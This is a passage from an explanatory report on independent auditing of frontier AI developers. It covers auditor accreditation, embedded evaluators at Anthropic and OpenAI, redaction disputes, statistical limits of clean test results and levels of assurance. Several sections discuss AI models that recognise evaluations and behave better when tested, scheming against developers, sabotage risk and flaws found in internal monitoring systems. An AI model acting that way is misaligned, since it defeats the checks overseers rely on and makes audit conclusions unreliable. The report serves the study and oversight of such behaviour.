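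The registry may also list few frontier auditors at first. California doesn't require frontier audits, and the audits Illinois requires will check compliance with Illinois law, so they probably won't count as covered. But California's SB 1119 requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Auditors of those chatbots may be the first to need the registry.

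### Who checks the checkers?

ANAB vouches for Schellman, and foreign accreditation bodies vouch for ANAB. Someone could still ask who vouches for those bodies, and adding another level would only raise the same question. This regress is a serious problem if each level is trusted only because the level above approves of it, but less so if someone also examines the evidence behind an auditor's conclusions.

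In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks the auditors of public companies. Congress created it in 2002 in response to the 2001 collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditors had approved its accounts. The board inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer. Its inspectors choose particular audits and read the working papers. In 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, inspectors found that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms, the share fell from 26% to 20%.

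These rates probably overstate how often audits fail, because inspectors choose many audits for their riskiness, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. But the auditors held licences and worked under far more detailed standards than any that exist for AI, and a fifth of the audits reviewed at the best-resourced firms still fell short. Accrediting AI auditors without inspecting their work would therefore probably leave many weak audits undetected.

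Auditors can corrupt the inspections too. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. Its staff revised working papers before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The PCAOB answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which answers to Congress. In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and transfer its work to the commission, although the final law left it in place. Oversight of auditors therefore depends on Congress's continued interest, which can fade.

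A second team can check auditors by repeating their audit, without having authority over them. This is how the engineering colleges in Gujarat showed that the auditors' readings were false. A second team helps most if it works differently from the first. Suppose each team overlooks a dangerous flaw one time in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will overlook the flaw only one time in 25. If both run the same standard tests, they may overlook the same flaws, and then the second audit will add almost nothing. Accreditation can make these shared mistakes more likely if it pushes every auditor towards one method.

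A public body could also test auditors directly by planting a weakness in a model, giving the model to several teams and seeing which teams find the weakness. Laboratories do something similar when they measure identical samples and compare the results.

Peer recognition costs less than either. Accreditation bodies already evaluate one another, and the association founded in 2023 planned a code of conduct and a certification scheme for AI auditors. Peers understand the work better than most officials do. But the field is so small that they are likely to know each other, and they all benefit if AI audits look reliable.

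If auditors publish their methods, people outside the profession can judge whether an auditor's tests could support its conclusion. California's registry will make some of this information public, although auditors may redact trade secrets. Auditors would still have to keep some of their tests secret from developers. Liability for negligent audits would give auditors a financial reason to be careful when nobody is checking their work.

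Inspecting finished audits seems the most valuable of these checks for frontier AI, partly because there will be so few audits that inspectors could look at every one. It is also the main check missing from SB 813. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a state report of 16 November 2026, recommends going further. Licensed IVOs would have to give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The state could revoke the licences of IVOs that lacked independence or expertise, and would consider assigning auditors to developers itself (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). A month before the report, Rif Saurous of METR told state senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The recommendations resemble a proposal for licensed private regulators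 by Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts behind the recommendations. The legislature would have to pass them into law.

A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, takes a similar approach. According to the Assembly committee, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, review their audit results and discipline those that break the rules. Large frontier developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year.

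### An accord without qualifications

The White House accord has no accreditation system. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord neither sets detailed standards for what auditors must test nor names the auditors. Desai adds that it doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor makes a similar complaint in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), and argues that a credible market would also stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

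Both critics have a commercial interest, since Schellman sells accredited AI audits and the second writer also audits technology companies. Requiring signatories to use accredited auditors would bring such firms business and exclude some of their competitors. The criticism is still correct, because the accord does leave these questions open, but the critics' interest is a reason to be cautious about the remedy. Desai accepts that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, that assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. The existing AI standards mostly concern management systems, so a rule based on them would probably favour firms like Schellman over research groups like METR.

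### Accrediting too early

Some people worry that governments will accredit AI auditors before anyone knows what a good audit looks like. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) describes a general dilemma in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and acting too late leaves people exposed. If accreditation comes too early, auditors may train their staff in the approved methods and developers may build their systems to pass those audits. A team with a better technique would then have to persuade the accrediting body to recognize it, and some techniques, such as those for analysing a model's internal workings, are still changing quickly.

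Industry groups have argued against regulation on the grounds that AI auditing is immature. The Assembly committee quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said that auditors needed certification, professional standards and legal consequences for misconduct. But they were opposing AB 1405, a bill that would supply some of these things. If auditing must wait for an established profession, and nobody will build that profession until the law requires audits, neither the audits nor the profession will develop.

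Accreditation could also shut out small research groups. The state agency estimated that running an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accountancy firm could afford that, but a university team might not. The legislature can avoid this by paying part of the cost. Researchers who test models on their own initiative wouldn't have to register, because AB 1405 covers only auditors who work on behalf of someone else.

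Separate state schemes would add to the burden. TechNet, a technology industry group, told the Assembly committee that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing different frameworks. An evaluator with 20 employees could spend much of its time on applications unless states recognized each other's approvals.

Whoever controls accreditation can also exclude groups for political reasons. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reported that, before the accord, Trump administration officials were skeptical of the evaluators best suited to the work because of their ideological leanings. Many safety evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. Published criteria and a right to appeal would make it harder for officials to reject a competent team for its members' opinions.

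These concerns apply more to technical methods than to professional conduct. Rules against auditing one's own work or hiding a financial tie don't depend on the science of AI, and other professions have used them for decades. California could reasonably enforce those rules now and leave methods open, as AB 1405 partly does by requiring auditors to follow recognized standards only where suitable ones exist. For technical skill, the agency could grant narrow, short-term approvals. For example, it could approve a team to test for network attacks for two years, without prescribing the tests, and renew the approval only after inspecting some of the team's work. Anthropic has proposed public funding for new organizations that want to become evaluators, which would help small groups get through the process. If the agency waited for mature methods before accrediting anyone, developers would decide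 who is competent to audit them.

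## What may outside auditors see and publish?

Even a well-qualified auditor can examine only what a developer lets it see, and this limits what it can honestly conclude. A team that can test the model without its filter can say whether the model is able to attack a network. With training records and internal logs, the team might also learn, for example, that the developer trained the model to refuse the exact requests in standard tests, or that the developer's own staff use an unfiltered version. The hospital will learn of these findings only if the team is allowed to publish them.

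Outside evaluators used to have little access. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release in 2023. Its testers could not train GPT-4 further to bring out hidden abilities, and they never had its final version. They worked under confidentiality agreements, and nobody had formally agreed that their findings would affect the release. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, noted that METR seemed to have had no special access since then.

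METR later asked people not to regard this work as auditing. It said its priority was developing the science of evaluation, and it wanted to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw AI companies and would warn the public of anything really concerning. That caveat still matters now that METR works inside those companies, because it has no official authority over them.

In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* still described third-party assessment as evaluating frontier models to confirm claims about their capabilities and safeguards. In May 2026, Apollo Research argued that evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings, because tests are less informative if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Testing a finished model also comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use.

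Evaluators inside a company can see all of this, but the company must show them its secrets. Apollo Research argues that a third party can review sensitive material and publish only its conclusion, which makes the developer's claim more credible while keeping the material private. It concedes that developers know their own training runs far better than outsiders could. But outsiders who specialize in detecting scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, could use their expertise at several companies. Apollo would gain from such an arrangement, and readers would have to trust the reviewer's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

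Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep some test questions secret from developers, which may be difficult for a team that works on the developer's own computers.

### Reviewing evidence the public can't see

METR had a way to report on confidential evidence before it had an office at Anthropic. In 2025, Anthropic asked it to review a report arguing that two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous misbehaviour that contributes to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared privately, including the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, samples of test data and the evidence behind the company's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger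 threshold. METR did not publish this material but tried to indicate which of its conclusions relied on it.

METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on. It followed up with questions, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

Anthropic then gave METR the redacted version and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts. METR considered four things:

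- how much Anthropic had removed, and what kind of information it was
- whether the company's stated reasons were sound
- whether the cuts struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether anything missing was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found that the redactions were fairly small and justified on balance, and confirmed that the public report marked every cut where it occurred. But some of the missing details were important for judging the models' capabilities, so METR recommended that Anthropic summarize them. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4. The figure is still not public, but readers can now tell that METR took it into account.

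METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed some of Anthropic's reasoning. It later acknowledged that its methods would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review.

Later reviews suggest that METR is willing to criticize a company whose cooperation it needs. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and promised to update its review if the public version changed in ways that affected its opinion. This makes it harder for a company to win approval for one text and publish another. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case on the risks of automated AI research. The case relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to be good evidence of overall risk.

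METR had already done more than read documents. It reports that one of its staff spent three weeks that spring attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR researchers access similar to an employee's. They are embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a developer and can use some or all of the resources its staff use. According to Infobae, they received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk evaluation teams. Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

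METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, information protected by attorney-client privilege and details of model architecture among them. METR can describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

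Infobae lists the same three categories as exceptions to what staff may tell METR. That would be a more serious limit than redaction, because METR can still use facts it has seen but can't publish to inform its conclusion.

The terms are much better than evaluators might have expected ten days earlier. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the negotiations, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic told Reuters that the sources' account did not accurately describe all its discussions with evaluators. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's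 consent.

Anthropic's outside evaluators fall into three tiers. METR, the only one in the top tier, has employee-like access and can publish without Anthropic's permission. Evaluators in the middle tier can also publish without permission but don't have employee-like access. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval before publishing their findings.

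Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and build a working relationship. Approval could prevent a new team from publishing a misread result or dangerous information, but it also lets the company block correct findings. The company could instead address most mistakes by commenting on a draft, and redact dangerous details.

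The lowest tier also falls short of Anthropic's own standard, because evaluators must ask permission to publish. The company says that evaluators of frontier models need expertise, economic and operational independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish their observations without prior restrictions.

Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, has a problem with independence. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial ties to the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard, even if its staff were honest.

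### Can six people cover a company?

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. Large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects that METR's researchers will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that press releases won't mention what they miss.

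Krell is probably right that six people can't review everything, especially if they also design their own tests. They could still investigate a few questions thoroughly. If METR chose those questions itself and didn't announce them in advance, staff would have reason to keep all their records in order. But METR would have to state which areas it had not examined, or readers might mistake silence for approval. Krell supports the arrangement as a pilot and wants the number of evaluators to grow as models become more capable.

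The comparison with banks has a second weakness, which more staff would not fix. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish its findings and hope that somebody acts on them. But bank examiners usually keep their findings confidential, so the public may learn more from METR than from the examiners.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

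OpenAI had tried embedded evaluation on a small scale over the summer. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. But OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and its devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

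The agreements of 16 November involve more people and allow more disclosure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong evaluations and adversarial tests do not bring out subversion.
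3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

Apollo will see relevant code and data, as well as reinforcement learning results, including the model's reasoning and rewards. It can also question versions of a model saved partway through training. This should help with the first claim, since Apollo can look for cases where training rewarded deception and check whether the model became more deceptive afterwards.

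OpenAI can limit this access to agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, poses a security risk or is its intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. But unfavourable evidence will often contain intellectual property too, so Apollo may find it hard to tell why OpenAI withheld it.

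The agreement also restricts Apollo's conversations with staff. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who is worried about a manager's decision might well keep quiet under those conditions.

Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week in March, for example, Apollo might confirm this from system logs. If OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule has some merit, because a casual remark may be wrong and a formal statement commits the company to an answer. But it also lets OpenAI keep a true account of its own failure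 out of the report if no other evidence survives.

Transluce has published more of its terms than the other assessors have. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the nonprofit's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also use some of their own tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

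However, Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. This could matter more than any single redaction, because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before the public can try it. If Transluce found that such a model was deceiving OpenAI employees who used it, it could not tell the public. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

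Transluce can also bring disputes about access or redactions to the same committee, but it must first raise them with its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to executives and the committee, and go directly to the committee if that isn't enough. This should help when a cautious manager refuses a reasonable request, but it is less reassuring when OpenAI as a whole has an interest in refusing, since the published terms don't provide for an outside arbitrator.

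OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A source told Reuters that developers had also discussed stricter rules, under which their own employees would observe embedded teams and evaluators could not work at two companies at the same time. Either rule might protect trade secrets, but observers would discourage staff from speaking freely, and a ban on working at two companies would make evaluators harder to find in such a small field. The ban would presumably apply to individuals, since METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

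METR seems to have more freedom at OpenAI than Apollo or Transluce. It can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining and change its tests as it learns more. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers to use. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, and even if Goodfire's work is useful, it makes Goodfire a questionable choice for the external auditor that the White House accord calls for.

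The table compares the three agreements whose terms on access and publication are best known.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions? | METR chooses its methods and criteria | Four agreed claims | Agreed topic: OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Which systems are open? | Internal tools similar to those of risk staff | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
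| Who may be interviewed? | Staff in general, with some subjects excluded | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Published terms don't mention interviews |
| Who can remove what? | Anthropic, in narrow categories | OpenAI, confidential information | OpenAI, non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
| May the auditor disclose the limits? | Yes, and may judge the redactions | Yes, including refusals to attest | Yes, including refused requests for access |

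The White House accord doesn't require its other four signatories to match either company's terms.

### Altman's promise

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, several researchers say that the November agreements fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow. Only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, she said, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with staff are important because "they help you find your blind spots."

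OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under examination.

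The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well be keeping its commitments under the White House accord, but not Altman's stronger pledge, which OpenAI did not mention when it announced the agreements. He still welcomes the assessments because nobody forced OpenAI to arrange them and the assessors are credible.

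Apollo has as many people for its four claims as METR has for the whole of Anthropic, so it is more likely to reach a well-supported answer on each claim. But it is less likely to discover a danger that nobody thought to include in its agreement. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. That assessment will be better evidence of whether OpenAI means to keep Altman's promise.

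OpenAI added to the doubts when it dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. All three later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluation. When OpenAI announced the agreements, Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". He knows more than most critics about how OpenAI treats outside evaluators, but he also has a personal dispute with the company. The dismissals don't prove that OpenAI wanted to weaken the assessments, but they show why evaluators' access shouldn't depend on one sympathetic employee.

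### Who decides what to remove?

Anthropic's redactions limited how detailed METR's estimates could be in its 5 November report on the company. METR did this work under a separate arrangement that began before the embedded program. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier.

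Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

This argument is serious because a safety report shouldn't help competitors accelerate. The same argument could also justify removing almost anything that explains a company's progress. The narrower categories in METR's embedded agreement should prevent some of these cuts, but Anthropic could still interpret "model architecture" broadly. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

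A developer can also influence a report without removing a finding. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of Reuters' reporting, OpenAI removed non-public data from the final report on the Hugging Face attack and also changed its structure, tone and emphasis. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same. Still, a reader may take a danger less seriously if it appears on page 40 instead of page one. The auditor should therefore keep control of the wording, even when the developer has good reason to remove a particular fact.

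Developers lose very little by letting auditors disclose the limits on their work. An auditor reveals no trade secret by saying that it asked for the March logs and didn't get them, and readers can then place less weight on its conclusion about March. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make them easier to compare with those of other assessments.

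But readers can't tell from disclosure whether the missing evidence would have changed the result, so someone who isn't choosing what to hide needs to see the full report. METR did this when it compared the two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete findings. A public authority would be better than either for this role, because it doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill and could order the company to act. The Illinois audit law requires developers to send the attorney general only the redacted copy. California's November proposal would give regulators the unredacted findings of IVOs.

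## How does testing a system to make it fail differ from interpreting a standard?

A regulator who obtained the full report on the network claim might find two conclusions in it. The first is that the developer's filter stopped all 300 of the auditor's attacks, which the auditor concluded after trying to make the system fail. The second is that the developer had "substantially complied" with its own safety framework, the verdict Illinois will require from 2028. To reach that verdict, the auditor had to interpret a standard and decide whether the facts meet it. The two conclusions can be wrong in different ways, so the regulator has to check them differently.

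### Errors, repetition and disagreement

A tester can miss a weakness, or report one that isn't there because attack code looks dangerous but doesn't run. Running the code usually settles the matter. An auditor who interprets a standard can misread the text, overlook a relevant fact or misapply the text to the facts. No experiment will settle whether a company that followed 18 of its 20 procedures has substantially complied, because that depends on the rule's purpose and which two procedures the company skipped.

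Another team can check a test result by running the same 300 attacks on the same version of the model. Its count of successful attacks may differ slightly, since a model can answer the same request differently each time, but a large gap would mean something had gone wrong. Another auditor can check an interpretation by rereading the framework, but the two auditors may agree only because they trained at the same firm. Their written reasons are more useful than their agreement, because readers can see where they would have decided differently.

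If two testers disagree about whether an attack works, at least one of them is mistaken or they have tested different things. But two auditors can agree on every fact and still disagree about compliance without either being careless. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to "prompt" review of safety incidents, then takes nine days to review one. One auditor may find this too slow because the model stayed on sale during that time. Another may accept it because the engineers needed a week to reproduce the fault.

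A model may also behave better if it recognizes a test, whereas a framework's text stays the same no matter who reads it. This difference isn't absolute, since employees can tidy their records before an auditor arrives.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) tries to reduce disagreement by making standards more exact. It separates adversarial tests from what it calls a criterion audit, in which an independent auditor checks a system against published conditions. Those conditions must let auditors form "an unambiguous opinion" from evidence they can obtain. The framework grew partly out of audits under a New York City law on bias in hiring software. Under that law, an auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 32% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 0.8, and any competent auditor with the same data should get the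 same number. But the city set no pass mark, so the ratio doesn't settle whether the software is fair enough. An exact criterion leaves the auditor less discretion, but whoever writes it still has to make the judgement.

### What a clean test can show

If a developer claims that its product never helps anyone break into a network, one working attack refutes the claim but doesn't show how often the product fails. One failure in 300 independent trials is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate anywhere from under 0.01% to about 1.8%.

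A test without failures limits how unsafe the product could plausibly be, though it can't prove that the product is safe. If the product fails in a share *p* of all attempts, the probability that *n* independent attempts produce no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians conventionally rule out any *p* that would make this probability less than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives the largest *p* not ruled out, which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

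| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 100 |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or even zero. The calculation also doesn't mean that, after 300 clean trials, there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%. That chance would also depend on how safe the product seemed before testing.

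The bound holds only if the trials are independent. An auditor could make 300 attempts by rewording each of ten attack methods 30 times. If all the rewordings of a method succeed or fail together, the auditor has run only ten independent trials, and up to about 26% of such methods might still work.

An attacker can also keep trying, and one who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers don't choose their methods at random either, and once one finds a method that works, others can copy it. The failure rate in use could then rise far above what the auditor measured. The bound is therefore most useful for accidents in ordinary use, where the auditor can draw tests from the kinds of requests customers make. Against a determined attacker, the testers' skill probably matters more than the number of attempts they make.

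### Models that recognize tests

Like Gujarat's factories, a model may be able to detect an inspection. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) reports that frontier models can often recognize when someone is evaluating them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. When one test and one real exchange were compared at random, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and human raters scored 92%. Several generations of models have appeared since, so Gemini's score is a poor guide to what the latest ones can do.

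A model may recognize a test without behaving differently in it, but if it does behave differently, the bound on its failure rate weakens quickly. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 60 of 300 clean trials provide evidence about its behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test, and its failure rate in those conditions could be about 5% instead of 1%. If it recognizes every test, the trials set no limit on how often it fails in real use.

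Li and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure both how easy a set of tests is for models to spot and how good each model is at spotting them. Auditors could use it to find which of their tests look most like ordinary work, and give less weight to clean results from the others. They could also look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test, if the developer lets them.

### Four levels of assurance

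Under the four-level scheme of Brundage and colleagues, finding no problems in a few weeks of testing supports less confidence than finding none after also reading the company's logs and questioning its staff.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Confidence it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal information; written statements from the company | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited adversarial testing; interviews with key staff | One system has no glaring problems, if the company's statements are true |
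| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training and test logs; incident records; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive adversarial testing; checking that the audited model is the one in use | The auditor would probably catch carelessness or selective reporting in the areas examined, but not a sophisticated fraud |
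| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions; authority to examine any area of concern | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | The auditor would catch most concealment |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers; inspections at short notice | Several independent teams; tests of the hardware; rewards for whistleblowers | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to deceive the auditors |

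Brundage and colleagues recommend the limited level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the moderate level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate very roughly that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a moderate one $1 million or more, and a high or very high one several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought the high level might be feasible in early 2027 and the very high level later that year, but only if large investments began soon.

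Auditors working at a high assurance level could find with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level doesn't mean that the company did well. The levels also don't correspond to probabilities. It is plausible that auditors who see more miss less, but Brundage and colleagues reason largely from practice in other industries and don't measure how many dangers an audit at each level would miss.

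They also suggest how an auditor might word a conclusion at the limited level: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This could be true of a model that succeeds in one attempt out of 20, or of one that helps only with familiar attacks, even though a familiar attack may be enough to shut down a hospital. The auditor has to decide what "reliably" and "novel" mean, and a reader who skips those words may think the model is safe.

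### Ijtihād

Better access to a developer's records wouldn't settle whether nine days is prompt. Muslim jurists have argued for centuries about what qualified people should do when the sources leave a question open. Reasoning to a ruling in such cases is called *ijtihād*. When a member of the public asks the question, the jurist who answers acts as a muftī, and the answer is a fatwā.

Jurists set demanding conditions for this work. Al-Ghazālī, who died in 1111, required knowledge of the Qur'an's legal verses, which he put at about 500, and of the reports about the Prophet that bear on law. A jurist also had to know Arabic, the points on which scholars had reached consensus, and the methods for deriving a ruling. People could rely on his rulings only if he had good character. But al-Ghazālī allowed jurists to qualify for one area of law at a time, so an expert in inheritance could rule on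 inheritance without mastering other areas.

A jurist also needs an accurate understanding of the facts. Fazal, in *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence*, explains that muftīs consult medical scientists about questions their own training doesn't cover, such as organ transplants and cloning. Some now deliberate in groups with specialists, a practice known as collective ijtihād. The scholar Mohammed Ghaly calls these scientists "co-muftīs" because they have begun to shape the rulings as well as supply the facts. The same could happen in an audit, because a security engineer who tells the lawyers that a model's answer "helps" an attacker is interpreting the word "helps" as well as describing the answer.

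Classical jurists distinguished definitive evidence (*qaṭʿī*) from presumptive evidence (*ẓannī*). Ahmad (2026) notes in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* that they often stated how uncertain their conclusions were. A text is definitive if its origin is beyond doubt and it has only one possible meaning. The Qur'an's fixed shares of inheritance are an example, and a jurist who contradicts them is wrong. The Qur'an's instruction that divorced women wait three *qurūʾ* before remarrying is presumptive, because the word can mean menstrual periods or the intervals between them. The Ḥanafī school counts the periods, while the Mālikī and Shāfiʿī schools count the intervals, so they give the same woman different dates for when she may remarry. Ahmad says the tradition expects such disagreement within reasonable bounds and doesn't treat it as a failure.

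Jurists also disagree about whether both sides can be right. Some hold that God has a correct ruling for every case, so when two jurists contradict each other, at least one has missed it. They cite the Prophet's saying that a judge who strives and is right earns two rewards, and one who strives and errs earns one. They argue that a judge could not err if there were no right answer. Others, including al-Ghazālī, hold that where definitive evidence is lacking, God has not fixed a ruling in advance, so every qualified jurist who follows what seems to be the strongest evidence is right. One argument for this view is that God would not require people to find an answer without giving them a sure way to reach it.

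The jurists usually illustrate the dispute with travellers who must pray towards the Kaʿba in Mecca but can't see it. Two travellers who read the stars differently will face different ways. The Kaʿba is in only one place, which favours the view that one answer is right. But each traveller has met the duty to pray by facing the direction the evidence supports, and both camps agree that an honest mistake by a qualified person is no sin. The dispute matters more for what happens next, because if there is a right answer, disagreement is a reason to keep looking for it.

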